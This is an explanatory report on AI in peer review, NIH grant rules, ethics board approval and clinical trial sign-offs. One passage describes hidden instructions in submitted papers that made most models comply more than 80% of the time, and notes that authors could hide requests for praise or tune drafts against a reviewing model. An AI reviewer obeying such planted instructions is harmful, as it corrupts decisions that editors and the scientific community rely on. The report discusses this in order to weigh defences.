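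AAAI's trial provided more information about each paper but didn't save reviewers any work. Some respondents complained that the long AI reviews gave them more to read. If AI had replaced one of the two human reviews in the first phase, people would have written about 23,000 fewer reviews, but nobody knows how that would have affected the decisions.

Authors can also get an AI review before they submit. ICML offered a tool for this in 2026, and 92% of the 869 people who answered ICML's survey said they would use it again. Pre-submission review may be the easiest way to save reviewers' time, because authors can fix errors before a reviewer sees them and the rules on reviewing don't have to change.

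### Six applications a year

NIH found that AI had enabled some principal investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. In July 2025 it issued notice NOT-OD-25-132 (NIH, 2025) in response, which limits each principal investigator to six applications per calendar year, starting with applications due on September 25, 2025. New applications, renewals, resubmissions and revisions all count toward the limit, but training grants, conference grants and some others are exempt.

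The six-application limit applies only to people who lead a project. A scientist who shares the lead on an application uses up one of her six, but she can be a co-investigator on any number of others, as University of Maryland, Baltimore's *NOT-OD-25-132* (2025) explains. The cap affected few applicants, since only 1.3% submitted more than six in 2024, according to NIH's *Apply Responsibly* (2025).

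The notice also excludes applications if AI has substantially developed them or any of their sections, because NIH does not consider them the applicants' original ideas. Applicants may still use AI for limited help, such as reducing administrative work. If NIH detects AI-developed content after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, disallow costs or end the grant. The notice is stricter than the ICMJE's rules for papers, which do not limit AI's share of the work.

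NIH can enforce the cap by counting names. The rule on AI-developed text is harder to enforce because the notice doesn't define "substantially" and detection software can miss reworked text.

Suppose a biologist's AI could draft sixty good applications a year. She could submit at most six as principal investigator, and she would have to develop those six largely herself. The other drafts might help her choose which ideas to pursue. The number of eligible people, rather than the speed of drafting, would limit how many applications her university could submit. To submit all sixty, it would need ten principal investigators, each willing to lead six projects and able to present them as original work.

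The cap saves reviewers a great deal of work. Three reviewers write critiques of each application, so sixty applications would need 180 critiques, while the six allowed under the cap need 18. Reed (2026), in *Recent Developments in NIH Peer Review*, describes a round in which 18,900 reviewers handled more than 30,000 applications, or nearly five critiques per reviewer. At that rate, one person's sixty applications would occupy almost forty reviewers for a full round.

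An applicant who sent sixty grant applications instead of six would gain only if others did not do the same. If one application in five succeeds, six bring her 1.2 grants on average and sixty bring 12. But if every applicant sent ten times as many and the budget stayed the same, only one in fifty would succeed, and her sixty would again bring 1.2. Applicants as a group would win no more money, and reviewers would have ten times as much to read.

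Applications to NIH have kept rising despite the cap. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the May 2026 round, and more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round before the small-business applications had arrived. NIH does not say how much of the increase comes from AI. The cap prevents extreme cases, but the total can still grow substantially because a scientist who used to send two applications can triple her output without exceeding the limit.

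NIH is having its review panels discuss fewer applications. Most panels will discuss 30% to 35% in the January round, compared with about half normally. NIH made this change to clear a backlog from the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, and kept it because of the volume of applications.

### Why the cap does not limit funded research

The six-application cap applies when a scientist competes for funding. Yearly continuations of an existing grant don't count toward it, and neither does the research itself. Once she has a grant, she can use AI to analyze ten times as much data or test ten times as many hypotheses, although her budget, her laboratory and the other approvals she needs may limit the work.

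A researcher who submits six applications a year can also run a large research program. If one in five succeeds and each grant lasts four years, she would hold about five grants at a time. Only 1.2% of NIH's principal investigators held five or more research project grants in 2025, according to NIH's *Request for Information* (2026).

That request, issued in June 2026, proposed a different cap, which would let a principal investigator hold only two, three or four research project grants at once. NIH estimates that a limit of two would free $3.53 billion for about 5,230 other grants, and argues that returns diminish as one person's funding grows, possibly because leaders can't oversee large and complex teams. AI could weaken that argument by making projects easier to manage, or strengthen it by giving each leader more output to check.

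A limit on how many grants a scientist can hold would move money between scientists without reducing the total, but it would restrict how much funded work one person could lead, however productive AI made her. NIH's *What We Heard From You Regarding the Proposed Cap* (2026) reports nearly 3,300 responses, with 40% opposed, 27% in favor and most of the rest mixed. Both supporters and opponents warned that scientists might put a colleague's name on a grant while keeping control of the work. As of August, NIH had not made a decision.

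### Could AI enlarge the supply of review?

Lovén gives the most general case for protecting reviewers. He describes peer review and grant panels as ways to manage a shortage of "qualified human attention", and argues that AI produces text that looks like expert judgment without the checking that makes judgment trustworthy. If AI helps writers and reviewers equally, there will be more submissions and more reviews, and a favorable review will mean less. He also thinks a scientific community will accept only so much delegated judgment before it stops trusting its journals, and that better tools alone can't raise this limit.

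The obvious reply is that the rules are partly responsible for the shortage. AAAI obtained almost 23,000 AI reviews in a day for less than $23,000. Even if reviewing a grant application cost a hundred times as much as reviewing a conference paper, a round of 35,000 applications would cost at most $3.5 million. If AI speeds up writing but isn't allowed to help with reviewing, human reviewers will fall further behind. Lovén himself would let AI do much of the checking of numbers, citations and code, and leave people to judge whether a result is interesting or sound. AAAI's results fit that division fairly well.

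Manipulation is a bigger obstacle than cost. ICML's hidden instructions worked on most models more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline, and an author could hide instructions asking for praise in the same way. A conference can scan for hidden text, but authors could also test drafts many times on a widely used reviewing model and learn to write what it rates highly. Human reviewers have predictable tastes too, but authors can't test drafts on them this way before submitting.

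For papers, the reply is persuasive enough to justify trials in which a secure AI tool replaces one human reviewer on a random sample of submissions. Journals could then compare the decisions on those submissions, and the errors found later, with those for the rest. A blanket ban prevents journals from learning whether the replacement works.

The reply is weaker for grants. NIH tells its reviewers that an application's score for importance limits its best possible overall score, and the AAAI system was worst at judging something close to importance. More reviewing capacity also would not increase the money available for grants. If AI review were cheap and reliable, NIH could raise its cap on applications and choose from a wider range of ideas, but applicants can already provide much of that benefit by using AI to pick their best six. NIH has a stronger case for keeping the cap than for its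 ban on AI in review, particularly now that most applications get no panel discussion.

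## Approval by an ethics board

An ethics board decides whether researchers may conduct a study on people, while peer reviewers and grant panels judge whether research is good enough to publish or fund. US rules reserve the ethics decision for the board's members but allow AI to do most of the supporting work. Much low-risk research does not go to a board vote.

### From a question to an approval

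Suppose a researcher wants to know why people with a lung disease stop taking their medicine. How much review she needs under the Common Rule depends on how she plans to find out. Working through the text of the rule, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018), she has to settle up to five points:

1. Is it research? The rule covers systematic investigations designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. If her hospital only counts how many of its own patients refill their prescriptions, so that it can send better reminders, the rule doesn't apply.
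2. Does it involve human subjects? These are living people with whom she interacts, or whose identifiable private information she uses. A public data set without identifiers doesn't count.
3. Is it exempt? The rule exempts eight categories of mostly low-risk research, which include most anonymous surveys of adults. Once someone has confirmed that her study fits a category, she can usually start.
4. Does it qualify for expedited review? The risk must be minimal, meaning no greater than people meet in daily life or a routine examination, and the procedures must be on a federal list. Recorded interviews and saliva samples would normally qualify.
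5. Any other study goes to a meeting of the full board. A trial that gives patients a new drug always does.

The federal list of expedited procedures dates from 1998, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services' page *45 CFR 46*.

The Common Rule does not specify who decides that a study is exempt. HHS recommends that researchers not decide for themselves, because they have a conflict of interest, and the board's staff often decide instead. Software can help, and more than 400 researchers have used a tool at Vanderbilt to find out whether their studies need review, according to Vanderbilt University's *One year in, Vanderbilt's SBER IRB evolves with researcher feedback* (2026).

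Few academics can avoid ethics review by finding private money. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants to reform ethics boards, notes that most prominent medical journals require a board's approval. Hospitals with federal funding must also send their studies to a board, whoever pays for them. Companies have more freedom. A firm that surveys its own customers at its own expense generally doesn't need a board's approval under the Common Rule. The World Health Organization's *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (2026) raises the concern that private companies may not submit their AI-related health research for ethics review.

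### Who votes, and who can approve alone

The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds, including at least one scientist and at least one person with mainly nonscientific concerns. Federal agencies repeat this rule under their own regulation numbers. Under the Energy Department's version, in FindLaw's *IRB membership* (2025), one member must have no other tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family, and members must sit out the review of any study in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can invite experts to help with an unfamiliar subject, but they "may not vote".

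For a full-board decision, a majority of the members must attend, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must vote in favor. FindLaw's *IRB functions and operations* (2025) also gives this rule. On the smallest lawful board, two of three members present could therefore approve a new drug trial.

An expedited study needs review by only one person, either the chair or an experienced member the chair picks. That person may approve the study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. At Brigham Young University, the assigned member has ten business days to respond, according to the university's *Types of Review*.

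After approving a riskier study, the board must review it again at least once a year, under another section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020). Expedited studies and those with only data analysis left normally don't need this yearly review.

### What the rule leaves open to AI

The rule requires a board to list its members by name, with their degrees, experience and ties to the institution, so on any ordinary reading a language model could not be a member. But only a few acts require a member, mainly voting and approving an expedited study. The rule does not restrict who or what writes the application, checks it for gaps, summarizes it for the members or drafts their letter to the researcher.

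Universities already encourage AI at the first of these stages. Northeastern University's *Leveraging AI for Easier IRB Submissions* gives researchers prompts for Anthropic's Claude, including one for reviewing the whole application against federal and university rules before they submit it. Appalachian State University has had its own AI tool since June 2025, which gives feedback on a draft's clarity and consistency and on whether the study might be exempt. The university's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* reports that more than 80% of the applications submitted there each year need edits. Better drafts could therefore save the board's staff a lot of correspondence.

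The office that receives applications can also use AI. In a conference presentation, Morningstar described a project at the University of Texas at Arlington to automate the first entry in the board's tracking spreadsheet, a clerical step that involves no ethical judgment. Each entry took a coordinator 5 to 10 minutes, and 10 to 20 arrived on an average day, which comes to about 200 to 800 hours over 250 working days. The University of California, San Francisco is working with the software firm Huron on a more ambitious system, which UC Tech's *AI your IRB* (2025) describes as automating checklists and flagging compliance gaps, with the eventual aim of reviewing the entire application before submission.

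A model could also advise the board's members. Under one proposal, "Chat-IRB", a purpose-built model would prompt a board to reconsider or justify a decision that departs from the board's precedents, as a co-author explains in an interview, Spirit of Science Policy's *Chat-IRB*. The model would have some influence over the outcome, but only the members would vote.

Board members disagree about how much AI use they should accept in applications. For *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools*, Kusterbeck (2025) interviewed several people who work on ethics review. Thomas Harter, who chairs a hospital system's board, wants researchers either to rewrite AI-written protocols or to disclose where they used AI, and his board now asks about AI use on its application form. Challace Pahlevan-Ibrekic, who directs regulatory affairs at a research institute, thinks boards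 should ask how far AI shaped the design rather than treat it as a problem in itself.

Harter also describes a weakness that predates AI. The principal investigator assumes that the board will catch errors, while the board assumes that the principal investigator has made sure the science is sound. If one model writes the protocol and another screens it, both sides could sign without reading it closely.

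Research without human subjects may also need a committee's approval. Testing a drug on mice requires approval from an animal-care committee. Federal policy for funded research requires that committee to include a veterinarian, a scientist, a nonscientist and someone from outside the institution. One designated member can approve a protocol unless another member calls for a full review. Work with engineered genes or viruses may need a biosafety committee's approval, though NIH's guidelines let researchers begin some lower-risk experiments as soon as they notify the committee. These committees leave roughly the same openings for AI as ethics boards do. In March 2026 Advarra, a company that runs a commercial ethics board, publicized a call for AI guidance covering all three kinds of committee (*New Paper Makes the Case for AI-Specific Guidance in Research Oversight*, 2026).

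### How long review takes

Boston University's medical campus publishes its review times every quarter. The table gives the third quarter of 2026, from Boston University's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026):

| Type of review | New studies | Median days in total | Median days at the board | Median days with the researcher | Days to finish 75% of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | 9 | 22 | 21 | 1 | 41 |
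| Expedited | 32 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| Exempt | 81 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 17 |

Two-thirds of the new studies were exempt and only 7% went to the full board. The typical wait was short, and in a survey covering 92 studies from the first half of the year, 91% of principal investigators agreed that the review time was acceptable. Exempt studies took longer than expedited ones, even though expedited studies carry more risk. The office may give exempt studies lower priority.

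A few studies took far longer than the medians, and some of the delay came from the researchers. The slowest expedited study took 108 days, but no expedited study spent more than 40 days with the board, so the researcher must have had that one for at least 68. The slowest full-board study took 109 days, split almost evenly between the board and the researcher. AI could shorten the researcher's share considerably by answering the board's queries and revising consent forms within an hour, but this would save at most a day on a typical study.

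At small institutions, the meeting calendar sets a minimum review time for full-board studies. SUNY Old Westbury's *Full board review dates and deadlines* lists one regular meeting a month in spring 2026, with a deadline ten days earlier. An application that arrived on February 15 could be reviewed on February 25, but one that arrived a day later had to wait until March 25. Reading applications faster would not shorten that wait unless the board also met more often.

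Boston starts timing when the researcher submits the application, so its measure excludes any earlier delay. The Institute for Progress describes a rare-disease study that used only stored samples and took two and a half years to approve. The university had steered the investigators toward an official "IRB writer", who took six months to produce a first draft, and rounds of contradictory edits followed. The institute later described the protocol, without names, to an independent board. That board thought the study would almost certainly have been exempt, and that the decision would have cost $1,105 and taken about a week. AI could have written the first draft in minutes, if the university had allowed the investigators to use it.

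The institute's broader comparison is less convincing. It compares review times at a single Veterans Affairs medical center between 2009 and 2011 with the times that BRANY, an independent board, publishes for itself. It finds that BRANY is faster and that the medical center's times vary widely. But the medical center's data are 15 years old, and the institute relies on informal conversations with academics to claim they are typical. Boston's medians suggest that at least one university board is now fairly quick.

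In the United Kingdom, a national service runs the committees that review health research, so a researcher doesn't depend on her own university's board. Reviews of commercially sponsored studies took 29 days in 2025, a record low and less than half the 60-day target, according to the Health Research Authority's *HRA Latest* (2026). That is close to Boston's median for full-board review, though the two may count the days differently. The committees gave final opinions on 3,990 studies in 2025. The authority also runs an online tool for checking whether a project counts as research. In its *Plan to enable safe, AI-powered innovation in health and social care research* (2026), the authority promises to update the tool for AI projects and to set expectations for AI-written protocols by 2028.

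### Why boards became cautious

Congress created the modern US system of ethics board review in 1974, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. For about the next twenty years, boards consisted largely of unpaid faculty who reviewed their colleagues' work with little federal attention.

Two deaths helped end that. In 1996 Nicole Wan, a volunteer in a University of Rochester study, died after researchers accidentally gave her a lethal dose of lidocaine, an anesthetic. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial, and investigators found that the researchers had not fully told him of the known risks. From 1998 to 2002, HHS halted or limited federally funded studies at eight leading institutions, including Duke and Johns Hopkins, for not following proper board procedures.

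Federal inspectors in those years looked largely at paperwork, such as whether a board had documented each step of its review. Universities responded by hiring full-time compliance staff. The sociologist Sarah Babb, whose work the Institute for Progress draws on, argues that boards shifted from protecting participants toward protecting their institutions from penalties. A university may lose millions of dollars in federal grants if its board approves a harmful study or keeps poor records, but it loses very little if the board delays a good study by six months, since the patients who would have benefited never find out.

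The institute cites an estimate that delays to ISIS-2, a large trial of heart attack treatments, caused several thousand deaths. The trial reported in 1988, a decade before the suspensions, so the later crackdown can't explain those delays. The case still shows how many deaths slow approval can cause when the treatment works.

Some of the precautions that followed go beyond federal requirements, and universities can drop them at any time. In February 2026 the University of Georgia stopped requiring several submissions for exempt studies. For example, a principal investigator who adds someone to the team now leaves a note in the file instead. The university expects the changes to save researchers and staff 700 hours a year (*Streamlined IRB process updates*, 2026). The changes needed no software, and the expected saving is comparable to the one Texas sought by automating its spreadsheet.

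### Sharing a board or choosing one

A trial at thirty hospitals once needed approval from up to thirty boards, each reviewing the same protocol. In 2018 NIH began requiring review by a single board for the multi-site studies it funds, and since 2020 the Common Rule has required the same for most federally funded studies at more than one US site.

The INVESTED trial, which compared two flu vaccine formulations in high-risk heart patients, was an early user of the shared model. According to the Institute for Progress, sites that relied on the central board got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for sites that used local review. This was a single, non-randomized comparison, so the difference may partly reflect which sites took part. An 81-day wait is still long for a protocol that another board has already examined. Sites also reported higher initial costs while they learned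 the process, and some continued parts of their own review after agreeing to give it up.

The institute would go further and let federally funded researchers choose any qualified board, including independent ones that charge a fee. Its proposal has two main parts:

- A university would have to accept the researcher's choice and could not repeat the ethical review or retaliate against her. It could still refuse to host a study for practical reasons, such as a lack of facilities.
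- Researchers would pay for review as a visible item in the grant budget. Universities now fund their boards from general overhead, so the in-house board looks free and an outside one looks expensive.

Drug companies already use independent boards, which reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. The institute found that these boards charge fees similar to those universities charge industry. It argues that they also have more experience with unusual trials and less reason to defer to a powerful professor. In Gelsinger's case, the lead investigator had a financial stake in a company that stood to gain from the trial, and the university depended on that company for substantial research funding.

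The obvious objection is that a board that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient, since a researcher who expects trouble from one board can go to another. The institute replies that all boards follow the same federal rules, that a failed audit can put a board out of business, and that no evidence shows university boards are ethically better. It would add spot checks and might limit the choice to accredited boards.

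In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, sent a made-up study of a surgical gel to three independent boards. Two rejected it. The third, Coast IRB, approved it and closed within months, after the deception became public. Leniency hurt Coast's business, but only because the GAO had tested it. Without regular tests of this kind, researchers can judge a board's speed far more easily than its rigor, so competition will tend to reward speed. Publishing how often each board demands changes would help a little.

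AI could make this problem worse. Joel Seah, a bioethics researcher whom Kusterbeck interviewed in 2025, expected commercial boards to adopt generative AI first because they can build and deploy it quickly. One of them, Univo IRB (2025), was already advertising AI in its workflow. Its marketing said that turnaround times had fallen by up to 60% for early customers, but gave no published method for that figure. *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research* (Zhao, 2025) reports critics' concern that commercial boards might put efficiency first. Letting researchers choose their board therefore seems best suited, at the start, to low-risk studies, where a lenient decision is least likely to hurt anyone.

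### How well language models review applications

Most published tests use models that are now well out of date, and they generally require less of a model than a board requires of its members.

*Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review* (Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) reports a Japanese pilot that tested whether GPT-4 and GPT-4o could extract basic facts from clinical research documents. Each model did each task ten times. GPT-4 got the study's aims and background fully right in 30% of its attempts and GPT-4o in 80%, and both scored 100% on the study's design and on its risks and benefits. One person did all the marking, and nobody compared the results with a real board's review. The pilot is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

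It still offers a useful warning about prompts. When Fukataki and colleagues gave GPT-4o a general prompt, it listed three to eight benefits for participants, and across the ten attempts these included compensation for health risks and protection of personal information. With a tailored prompt, it listed the same two benefits every time. Boards weigh a study's risks against its benefits, so listing compensation for injury as a benefit could make a study look better than it is.

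A British study compared models on tasks closer to the routine work of a board's office. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot with 32 standard queries about the information sheets in six clinical trial applications. Two blinded reviewers assessed the answers. Claude was the most accurate and found the most departures from the official guidance.

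Models have done worse on questions of judgment. In a 2024 study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, four general-purpose models gave appropriate information about informed consent when suitably prompted, but performed poorly when judging whether a placebo group was acceptable, what risks participants faced and how to reduce them. WHO still relied on this result in its September 2026 report. The result is weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable, but they should be tested before anyone assumes the weakness is gone.

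Any new test will lack a reliable set of right answers. The Institute for Progress cites a review of 52 studies which found that boards reach different judgments on identical protocols, so a model that matched one board perfectly would disagree with others. The AAAI researchers got around a similar problem in peer review by planting known errors in papers. Ethics researchers could do the same with applications, for instance by removing a known side effect from the consent form or adding a placebo group where an effective treatment exists. They could then count how many of the flaws models and board members find. The test should also include harmless applications, because a model that objects to everything would find every flaw and still be useless.

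The risks of using AI in ethics review also need testing. *EthicAlly* (2025), which presents a prototype for giving ethics support to researchers in the social sciences and humanities, notes that little empirical work has tested whether the common worries are justified.

### Should AI decide the low-risk cases?

The case for letting AI decide is strongest for exempt studies. The Common Rule doesn't require a board member to make most decisions about them, so a university could hand those decisions to software without waiting for a new regulation. Exempt studies also make up most applications, at least in Boston, so staff could spend more time on difficult studies. Decisions would also be more consistent, since one model can apply the same standard to every application.

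Instant approval would shorten a survey project by a larger proportion than a drug trial. Suppose AI designs an online survey in a day, volunteers fill it in over two days, and AI analyzes the answers on the fourth. Boston's median wait of seven days for an exempt study would extend the project from four days to eleven. A series of ten surveys, each depending on the results of the one before, would spend 70 days waiting unless the first application described the whole series. Instant decisions would remove nearly all of that wait.

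WHO lists several risks of using AI in ethics review. Models produce false information, they may leak confidential protocols, and reviewers may defer to them too readily. Some of these risks matter less for exempt studies. A university can run a model on secure systems, and board members rarely see exempt applications now, so they would lose little practice in moral reasoning, although staff would lose some. WHO is especially concerned about poorer countries, where committees still need to build their skills. Simple applications are a sensible place for new reviewers to learn.

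A more serious worry is that a researcher could reword her application until the model classified it as exempt, without changing the planned research. WHO notes that researchers could use the same models to avoid phrases that raise concern. A university could log every attempt, send repeated attempts to a person for review, and discipline anyone who gave false answers. These measures would catch clumsy cheating but not a researcher who tested her wording on her own copy of a similar model.

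The most serious mistake would be to label a risky study as low-risk. A questionnaire about domestic violence might look like any other survey, yet it could endanger a participant whose partner sees the answers. Boston's 81 exempt studies in a quarter come to about 320 a year. If a model wrongly cleared 1% of those, about three studies a year would escape proper review. A person who rechecked a random tenth of the decisions would have only about a 27% chance of catching at least one of the three. Universities would need to pool their audits to learn the model's error rate. They would also need to measure their own staff's error rate the same way, since people misclassify studies too.

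Kusterbeck's interviewees also ask who would be responsible if the AI missed something. For exempt studies, a reasonable answer is the university, which has promised the government that it will follow the Common Rule and would be responsible for its software's mistakes as it is for its staff's. A sensible policy would let a model clear exempt applications that fall well inside a category, send anything involving children, sensitive subjects or identifiable data to a person, and publish the audit results.

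Expedited studies are different because the regulation requires a board member to approve them. AI could still prepare the whole file. ADA News' *Streamlining research proposal review process with AI* summarizes a study in which AI tools gave guidance on the criteria for expedited review, though its investigators wanted people to check the output. A good analysis might cut a member's review time from two hours to ten minutes. The typical expedited study in Boston took five days, most of it probably spent in a queue, since hardly anyone spends five days reading one application. A board that wanted faster approvals could have AI prepare each file on arrival and ask a member to decide the same day.

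## Running a clinical trial

A drug trial needs several human sign-offs besides the ethics board's approval, from the sponsor's first application to the FDA's decision on whether the drug can go on sale. AI may prepare nearly all the documents, but a person has to make each commitment or decision. Waiting for these approvals takes roughly a tenth of a typical drug's development time. Recruiting patients, treating them and following their health take much longer.

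### Who signs what

The main steps of a US drug trial, apart from ethics review, come in this order:

| Step | Who must act | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Application to test the drug in people (IND) | The sponsor or its representative signs | Prepare the whole file |
| 30-day review | FDA staff decide whether to stop the trial | Help staff read the file, but not issue a hold |
| Investigator's statement (Form FDA 1572) | The investigator at each site signs | Fill in the form, but not sign it |
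| Informed consent | Each participant signs | Explain the trial under supervision |
| Medical care | A qualified doctor takes responsibility | Monitor patients and suggest treatment under supervision |
| Safety reports | The investigator judges the likely cause, and the sponsor informs the FDA | Spot problems and draft reports under supervision |
| Approval for sale | An FDA official signs | Prepare the application and help staff review it, but not approve it |

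A trial can start after the 30-day review unless the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, orders a hold. If the division is short of staff, the wait stays at 30 days but the review may become less thorough, whereas an overworked ethics board delays trials.

### Who can be an investigator

By signing Form FDA 1572, the investigator promises to follow the protocol and report harmful events to the sponsor. She also promises to ensure that participants give informed consent, that an ethics board reviews the trial and that her staff know their obligations. She must keep accurate records and let the FDA inspect them. A deliberately false statement on the form is a crime. If an investigator repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules, the FDA can bar her from testing new drugs.

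US regulations define an investigator as an "individual" who actually conducts the trial, which excludes software. The investigator doesn't have to be a doctor, but the FDA advises that one who isn't should have a physician on the team who is responsible for medical decisions. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation is stricter and requires the investigator to be a doctor or belong to another profession that the country accepts for this role because its members have the necessary scientific knowledge and experience in patient care. An AI system doesn't qualify, regardless of its medical knowledge, because it doesn't belong to any such profession.

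Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6(R3), investigators may delegate tasks but remain responsible for the results. The Reagan-Udall Foundation's *Enhancing Early-Stage Drug Development in the United States* (2026) explains that, under the guideline, they should also concentrate on the data and procedures that matter most for safety and reliability. (Congress created the foundation to support the FDA's work, and a biotechnology trade group paid for the meeting behind the report.) Investigators could therefore let AI handle routine data entry, with light checks, and save their attention for decisions that affect patients.

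None of these rules limits the number of participants one investigator may supervise. Suppose an investigator has ten hours a week for a trial, and each participant's records, reports and decisions take her half an hour a week. She can supervise 20 people. If AI cuts the time per participant to ten minutes, she can supervise 60, provided ten minutes is enough for her to notice when something is wrong.

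### Consent, medical care and safety reports

Under US rules, each participant or their legal representative must sign a consent form that the ethics board has approved, with narrow exceptions such as some emergency research. The investigator must obtain this consent but may delegate the consent discussion. FDA guidance allows interactive electronic programs to present the information, as long as participants can ask questions and get answers. An AI system could therefore explain the trial in a participant's own language, as many times as needed, with staff available to help.

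EU law is less permissive about this. It requires an interview with a qualified member of the investigating team, who must also sign the form. The interviews take little time at each site. If each lasts an hour, a trial with 1,000 participants at 200 sites needs an average of five hours per site.

ICH E6(R3) gives overall responsibility for medical care to a qualified physician or, where appropriate, a dentist or other health professional. AI may monitor a patient's test results and suggest a lower dose, but the doctor is responsible for the decision. Licensing laws usually require the same.

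When a participant suffers a serious adverse event, the investigator must tell the sponsor immediately and judge whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused it. The sponsor then has 15 days to report a serious and unexpected suspected reaction to the FDA, or seven days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. AI can draft the report in minutes and compare the case with others from every site. Faster reports would make the trial safer but would not shorten it, because the trial normally continues while the report is prepared.

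### How much of the time is waiting for approval

Typical US figures for each stage suggest that approvals account for only a small share of a drug's path to market:

| Stage | Time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an FDA advisory meeting to IND submission | 380 days on average | Tests and paperwork |
| FDA review of the IND | 30 days | Sign-off |
| Ethics approval and contracts with hospitals | Up to 13 months | Mostly paperwork and bargaining |
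| First human trial to application for approval | 9 years on average | Recruitment, dosing, follow-up and analysis |
| FDA review of that application | About 12 months | Sign-off |

The first three figures come from HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), the roadmap for this year's US reforms, and the fourth from the Reagan-Udall Foundation. The last is the FDA's target for a standard review of a drug with a new active ingredient.

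The stages take about 12 years in total. The FDA's two reviews account for 13 months of that, and ethics review adds about three weeks if the board is as quick as Boston University's, so waiting for approval makes up around 9% of the total. Later trials also need ethics approval, and five more reviews at the same pace would raise the share to about 12%. These figures are rough because they mix averages with a maximum and a target, and the nine years probably include pauses while companies raised money or decided whether to continue.

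Nearly all of this waiting comes at the end. The process can last more than two years, but the FDA and the ethics board together need less than two months of it before the first participant takes the drug.

Nintedanib, a drug for pulmonary fibrosis, gives a clearer picture of the last few years. Its two main trials began in May 2011 and enrolled 1,066 patients. Each patient took the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks and then had four weeks of follow-up. The trials ended around October 2013, the company applied for approval in May 2014, and the FDA approved the drug that October. The 41 months divide roughly like this:

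- Recruitment: 16 months
- Dosing, counted for the last patients to join: 12 months
- Follow-up: 1 month
- Analysis and paperwork: 6.5 months
- FDA review: 5.5 months

The FDA gave nintedanib priority, so this review took less than half the usual time. An instant decision would have shortened the 41 months by 13%. Halving the recruitment time would have saved more.

AI could speed up recruitment without any change to the sign-off rules. HHS cites a 2024 study in which fewer than 5% of cancer patients received treatment in a trial, although more than 70% were willing to take part. Doctors have little time to look for suitable trials, and the eligibility criteria are long and complex. HHS wants to make protocols machine-readable so that software can match them with patients' records. Language models can already read ordinary protocols, so access to the records may be the bigger obstacle.

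### Evidence from people is a separate requirement

US law lets the FDA approve a drug only if there is "substantial evidence" that it works, including well-controlled trials in people. The trials of nintedanib measured how fast patients' lung function declined over a year, so patients would still have taken the drug for that long even if software had granted every approval in a second.

Producing the required evidence usually costs far more than getting the sign-offs. The Reagan-Udall Foundation estimates that developing a drug can cost over $2 billion, including the cost of failed research. But trials stop many bad drugs. Between 2014 and 2021, 63% of phase 1 drugs moved to phase 2, 31% of phase 2 drugs moved to phase 3, and 58% of phase 3 drugs led to an application for approval. At these rates, only about 11 of every 100 drugs that enter human trials reach an application. Companies drop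 some of the others for commercial reasons, but many turn out to be unsafe or ineffective after doing well in the laboratory. Until AI can predict these failures reliably, abolishing the evidence requirement would put many such drugs on the market.

The FDA can still ask for less evidence. In draft guidance revised this year, it clarifies when a company may rely on one well-controlled trial plus confirmatory evidence. Congress has allowed this since 1997, though two trials were long the norm. If nintedanib had needed only one trial, with half as many patients in total, and the same hospitals had all recruited for it, recruitment might have taken eight months instead of 16, saving more time than abolishing the FDA's review would have.

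### What the US reforms of 2026 change

On June 22, 2026, HHS (2026) launched Operation TrialBlazer to bring early trials back to the United States. *Make US INDs Great Again*, an article on a venture investor's blog, reports that the number of INDs had fallen from 2,182 in 2020 to 1,960 (Harding, 2026). Over roughly the same period, China's annual phase 1 trials rose from 601 to 1,168. Most of the reforms move human approvals or leave them unchanged.

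One reform clarifies what manufacturing data the FDA requires, without removing any required signatures. Some companies send long-term results on how well a drug keeps, when results covering the length of the first trial would be enough. The FDA forecasts that clearer requirements can save companies 6 to 12 months by sparing them tests they don't yet need. HHS gives the same range for clearer IND requirements as a whole, so the part due to manufacturing data may be smaller.

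Harding argues that companies submit too much because the FDA applies its requirements inconsistently and they fear a clinical hold. He doubts that they misunderstand the rules. If he is right, a clearer web page will save much less than six months unless reviewers also become more predictable.

The Expedited IND Pilot is more ambitious. The FDA (2026) opened it to applications on September 15 and closed them on October 30. It was due to choose the participants by December 18, according to Nguyen, in *An Express Lane To Clinical Testing?*. The process works as follows:

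1. The sponsor teams up with a qualified research institution, such as a university hospital or a firm that runs trials. The institution gives advice on the safety tests, the manufacturing data and the plan for the trial.
2. The sponsor sends the FDA each part of the application when it is ready, and the FDA comments on it. At present, companies usually get one advisory meeting and then submit everything together.
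3. An ethics board reviews the draft protocol, and hospitals start preparing, while the FDA is still reading.
4. The 30-day clock starts when the last part arrives. Since the FDA has already seen the rest, it may clear the trial early.

The pilot removes no human approval. It moves the ethics board's review and much of the FDA's reading earlier, and adds advice from the outside institution. In its *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), the FDA kept sole authority to impose holds, disqualify investigators and carry out inspections. The MRCT Center (2026), a Harvard-affiliated group that studies trials, urged the FDA to state that the pilot does not change the rules on consent, safety reports and investigators' qualifications.

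Privately funded trials at several sites can still need a separate ethics review at each one. The FDA is considering a regulation that would remove some of these approvals by extending the Common Rule's single-board requirement to such trials.

ARPA-H launched the SURPASS program on September 30. Owens (2026) reports in *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials* that the program will fund teams for five years to test automation, analysis of data during the trial, and trial designs without separate phases. The program has barely begun, but its manager sees no reason why it can't aim to halve timelines and cut costs to a tenth.

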